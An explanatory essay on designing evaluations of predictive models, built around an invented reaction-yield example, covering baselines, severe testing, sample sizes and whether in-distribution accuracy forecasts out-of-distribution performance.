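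## Designing a test whose result carries over to untested situations

When nobody knows a reaction's yield, a chemist can still test a model on reactions of the same kind whose yields are known. For the result to carry over, the chemist has to choose those reactions with the unknown one in mind and check that a much simpler method wouldn't have predicted their yields just as well.

Suppose a model was trained on thousands of reactions in one family, all run at 60 degrees or below. A chemist wants to use it for new catalysts at around 90 degrees, and can run 400 reactions as a test. The test results are invented.

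### What to decide before running any reactions

The chemist first writes down the reference class, which is reactions of this family at 80 to 100 degrees with catalysts absent from the training data. Because of the generality problem, the same results give different success rates depending on the reference class, so someone who has already seen the results can pick a class with a high rate. The chemist then draws the catalysts at random from those the laboratory might use. If the test covers only catalysts already on the shelf, its result applies only to catalysts like those.

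Next, the chemist grades the reactions by their distance from the training data:

- The 280 *near* reactions use familiar catalysts at 60 degrees or below, in new combinations with other ingredients.
- The 80 *middle* reactions have either a new catalyst or a temperature of 80 to 100 degrees.
- The 40 *far* reactions have both, and each uses a different catalyst.

These numbers roughly match the mix of questions that the laboratory asks the model. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* (Ismail, Landrum and Riniker, 2026) describes a similar grading for yield models, based on whether the test reactions contain no new ingredient, one new ingredient, or a new pair.

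Counting new ingredients is a crude way to measure how far a test is from the training data. *Multimodal Transformer-based Model for Buchwald-Hartwig and Suzuki-Miyaura Reaction Yield Prediction* (2022) reports an R² of 0.72 for new additives but only 0.2 for new ligands, the molecules that bind to the catalyst's metal. The two figures come from different types of reaction, which may explain part of the gap. Bradshaw and colleagues withheld one kind of Suzuki coupling, a common way of joining carbon atoms, from training, and their model's accuracy on it fell by less than 10 percentage points. Withholding every kind of Suzuki coupling reduced accuracy far more.

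A reaction far from the training data may also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to its novelty. Bradshaw and colleagues checked this by training a second model on 1,000 examples of the withheld class, which showed how hard the class was to predict when it was no longer new to the model. The chemist can more easily run some reactions twice. If repeats differ by 5 percentage points, even an excellent model will have errors of about that size.

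The test reactions shouldn't differ more from the training data than the reactions the chemist will ask about. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that random test sets overestimate models' performance and very dissimilar ones underestimate it. Tests on data newer than the training data gave the most realistic estimates.

Finally, the chemist files the model's predictions before running any of the reactions, which rules out leakage. Each prediction consists of a yield and a range that the model gives a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The chemist also files the scoring rule and a rule for handling failed runs, along with the requirement that the model must beat every baseline on the far reactions to pass.

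In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) followed such a plan, fixing hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the scores of leading AI models on twelve benchmarks. One hypothesis required a figure to fall by at least 15 percentage points, and Zhu reported a failure when it fell by 14.9. But the plan didn't specify which type of statistical model to use for another comparison, and the result was positive with linear models and negative with tree-based ones. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) disputes that filing a plan helps when researchers may depart from it. The chemist can at least list every departure, as Zhu did.

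### What the average hides

The chemist compares the model with three baselines. The first always predicts the average yield in the training data, the second copies the yield of the most similar known reaction, and the third predicts yield from temperature using a straight line fitted to the training data. Ismail and colleagues think this field should require comparison with methods that need little computation. On one of their datasets, computationally demanding quantum-chemical descriptions of the molecules gave an average error of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for simple structural descriptions. Baselines also matter in biology, where adding up two genes' separate effects beat seven AI models.

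The table gives the average error in percentage points of yield.

| Method | Near (280) | Middle (80) | Far (40) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 12 | 30 | 8.9 |
| Nearest known reaction | 8 | 15 | 24 | 11.0 |
| Average yield | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20.2 |
| Straight line | 18 | 22 | 33 | 20.3 |

In the last column, the model is the best method for the laboratory's usual mix of questions. But on far reactions it did worse than predicting the same yield every time, so it failed the chemist's test. Reporting only the last column would hide that failure. The model's overall lead also depends on the mix, since with equal numbers in each group it would tie with the nearest-reaction method at 15.7.

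The model's stated confidence has the same problem. Its 90 per cent ranges contained the true yield for 252 near reactions, 64 middle ones and 18 far ones. That is 84 per cent of all the reactions, which looks only slightly overconfident, but 45 per cent of the far ones. The chemist could use the errors on the 40 far reactions to calculate conformal ranges for further reactions of that kind, though the ranges would be very wide.

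An average error can also hide failures at one end of the scale. Ismail and colleagues compared two yield models on 13 groups of reactions and found that both often failed to predict high yields. In a group with about as many high yields as low ones, the average error was about 30 percentage points. In another group, the models failed in the same way, but the average error was only about 15 points because most of the reactions had low yields. The lower figure is misleading because chemists mainly want to find high-yielding reactions.

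### Whether an ungrounded model would have failed

A pass by the chemist's model would have been good evidence only if a model without relevant knowledge would probably have failed. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test *severe*. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she says that data support a hypothesis if they agree with it and if, with high probability, a false hypothesis would not have passed so well.

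Suppose the chemist asks a model whether each of 20 far reactions will yield at least 50 per cent, and sets a passing mark of 15 right answers. A model that guesses at random has only a 2.1 per cent chance of passing, but if 16 of the reactions yield at least 50 per cent, a program that always answers "yes" will pass.

The chemist can prevent this by pairing the 40 far reactions and asking which reaction in each pair will have the higher yield, with the order in each pair chosen at random. Always giving the same answer is then no better than guessing. If both reactions in a pair run at the same temperature, a model that assumes hotter is better can't tell them apart. A method that copies the nearest known reaction could still do well, so the chemist has to score that method on the same pairs for comparison.

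This is also why the near reactions do little to answer the chemist's question. The model predicted them to within 5 percentage points, but copying the result of the nearest known reaction came within 8, so a model could do well on them without knowing how heat affects an unfamiliar catalyst.

Trying many models makes a test less severe. If the chemist gives the 20 questions to 20 models that all guess, the chance that at least one passes is 34 per cent. Some Bayesian statisticians disagree that the number of models tried affects the evidence. They compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and 15 right answers out of 20 are about 14 times more probable from a model with 75 per cent accuracy than from one that guesses, whether the chemist tried one model or twenty. But if most models are poor, Bayesians can give each a low starting probability of being good, and a ratio of 14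 may not raise it far.

Mayo also objects that such a ratio involves only the two hypotheses someone chose to compare. Seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it barely tests the claim that 90 per cent are white. Likewise, a model that beats random guesses by a wide margin may still be copying its nearest example. On either view of evidence, the chemist should report how many models were tried and include the most plausible shortcuts among the baselines.

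### How many reactions are enough

Suppose a model predicts that each of 60 reactions will be usable, and all 60 are. Its true error rate could still be about 5 per cent, because a model with that rate has a 4.6 per cent chance of getting 60 right in a row (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). This is an example of the *rule of three*, which says that if n independent cases produce no errors, the upper 95 per cent limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 cases without an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication in a particular procedure.

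Small advantages over guessing take even more work to detect. To tell 60 per cent accuracy from 50 on yes-or-no questions, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent *power*), the chemist needs:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

By the same formula, it takes 47 questions to distinguish a model with 70 per cent accuracy from guessing, and 782 for one with 55 per cent. Twenty pairs of far reactions are therefore enough only if the model is very accurate.

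For the errors in yield, the 40 far reactions are more informative. The model's average error on them was 8 percentage points larger than the error from always predicting the average yield. If the standard deviation of this difference across reactions is 20 points, its standard error is 20/√40, or 3.2 points, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With ten far reactions, the same gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. A chemist who cares mainly about far reactions should spend most of the budget on them, even though this makes the test less like the laboratory's usual work.

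All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose the 60 reactions without an error used only six catalysts, ten times each. If a catalyst either works every time or fails every time, the chemist has six independent cases, and the limit on the error rate rises from 5 per cent to 39. Usually the dependence is weaker. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

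Here m is the number of reactions per catalyst and ρ is the correlation between results with the same catalyst. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 reactions are equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

Dependence of this kind is common in real data. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) predicts whether molecules can enter the brain. Its confidence interval became 2.4 times wider when the test withheld whole families of molecules with the same core structure. The paper's explanation is that there are fewer independent families than molecules.

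A model can also look better than it is when the test contains cases related to those it trained on. Chemists often publish many similar reactions in one document, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Bradshaw and colleagues' model predicted the right product 65 per cent of the time on such a split, 58 per cent when whole documents were withheld from training, and 55 per cent when all of an author's reactions were withheld.

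### Whether success in familiar conditions forecasts success in new ones

Testing forty far reactions takes time and money, so it would help if a model's score on near reactions could predict its score on far ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) gave good reason to hope so in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's accuracy in the training conditions against its accuracy in new ones. With suitably scaled axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 classifiers tested on a new collection of similar photographs, R² was 0.997. Accuracy generally fell in the new conditions, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

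Such a line can't replace the test, because drawing it requires results from other models under the new conditions. It can then forecast how one more model will do there. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that recognised tumours with 95 per cent accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, to 95 per cent at a new hospital.

Later work found that the relation can even reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that models with higher scores in familiar conditions can do worse in new ones, so someone who picks the top scorer may miss the best model for new conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this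 reversal.

Even a strong positive correlation between accuracy in familiar and new situations can hide a negative one in most of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested models on chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training. Across models, accuracy there had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on familiar hospitals. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77 per cent of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The two figures can differ this much because the overall correlation depends most on the images where models differ most. Finding a negative subset is less surprising because the researchers searched for one, but they checked the subsets on models that had played no part in the search. The method also doesn't find large reversals everywhere, since in another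 dataset the largest such subset was only 6 per cent of the images.

In chemistry, the correlation between models' scores on familiar molecules and their scores on new ones depends on how researchers define "new". Fooladi and Vu (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, report a correlation of about 0.9 when the test molecules had new core structures, but about 0.4 when they came from separate clusters of similar molecules. *BOOM* (2025) found that models with low scores on familiar molecules also had low scores on new ones, but a high score on familiar molecules did not guarantee a high score on new ones. Researchers can therefore use familiar molecules to reject bad models without testing them on new ones. Models that predict reaction yields fit this pattern too. Liu, Moroz and Isayev (2023), in *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness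 in predicting yields*, describe models that reached an R² of about 0.9 on one set of systematic experiments, while models of this kind failed to generalise to large collections of published reactions.

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained the same 48 network designs on each of several biological tasks and measured whether the designs kept their ranking in new conditions. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 for properties of molecules, 0.19 for cancer drugs absent from training, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks. In the second protein task, every test protein was fitter than the best one in training, and the best network was typically four times as wide as the one that did best on familiar data. In the first, no usable network beat the training average in 18 of 20 repetitions. The only networks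 that seemed to succeed had collapsed and gave almost the same answer every time, which a comparison without the training-average baseline could have mistaken for success.

Test results carry over somewhat better for the newest general models. Zhu found that scores on the twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, so a model that does well on eleven will probably do well on the twelfth. Much of this correlation arises because newer models are better at most things, and it helps predict a model's rank more than its error rate. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took AI agents that had reached the top of the CORE-Bench benchmark and tested them on 19 tasks from a different mix of fields, mainly engineering and physics. The five best agents were again statistically indistinguishable, but 19 tasks can't separate agents unless their success rates differ greatly. An agent that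 solved 17 could have a true success rate anywhere from 69 to 97 per cent.

### Cases that no test can cover

Some failures are too rare to test for. By the rule of three, showing that a catalyst decomposes violently in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without an accident. A chemist with only 60 safe runs gets an upper limit of 5 per cent, which is a poor estimate of the danger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends combining the results with other information. For example, if similar catalysts had one violent decomposition in 500 runs, and the chemist considers those runs equally relevant, the combined estimate is 1 in 560, or about 0.2 per cent. This estimate could be wrong if the catalysts are less similar than the chemist thinks.

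Other tests are too dangerous at full size, but the chemist can run a small version in a flask. A reaction that stays cool in the flask can still overheat in a factory vessel, because a vessel ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much and produces a thousand times the heat, but has only a hundred times the surface to lose it through. The flask is a good test of the model's predictions about how fast the reaction releases heat, and engineers can calculate the effect of size separately. Records of past accidents can also help if the developers withheld them from training, as researchers did with strong storms.

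The chemist can't measure a frequency in a one-off case, such as a catalyst of which only one batch exists, but can ask the model for other predictions that follow from its explanation for the first. If the model predicts a low yield at 90 degrees because the catalyst will break down, the chemist can ask which products the breakdown would form, then heat a few milligrams of the catalyst on its own and look for them. A model that had only guessed the low yield would be unlikely to name the right products. Finding them would support the mechanism, but wouldn't show how much the breakdown would reduce the yield.
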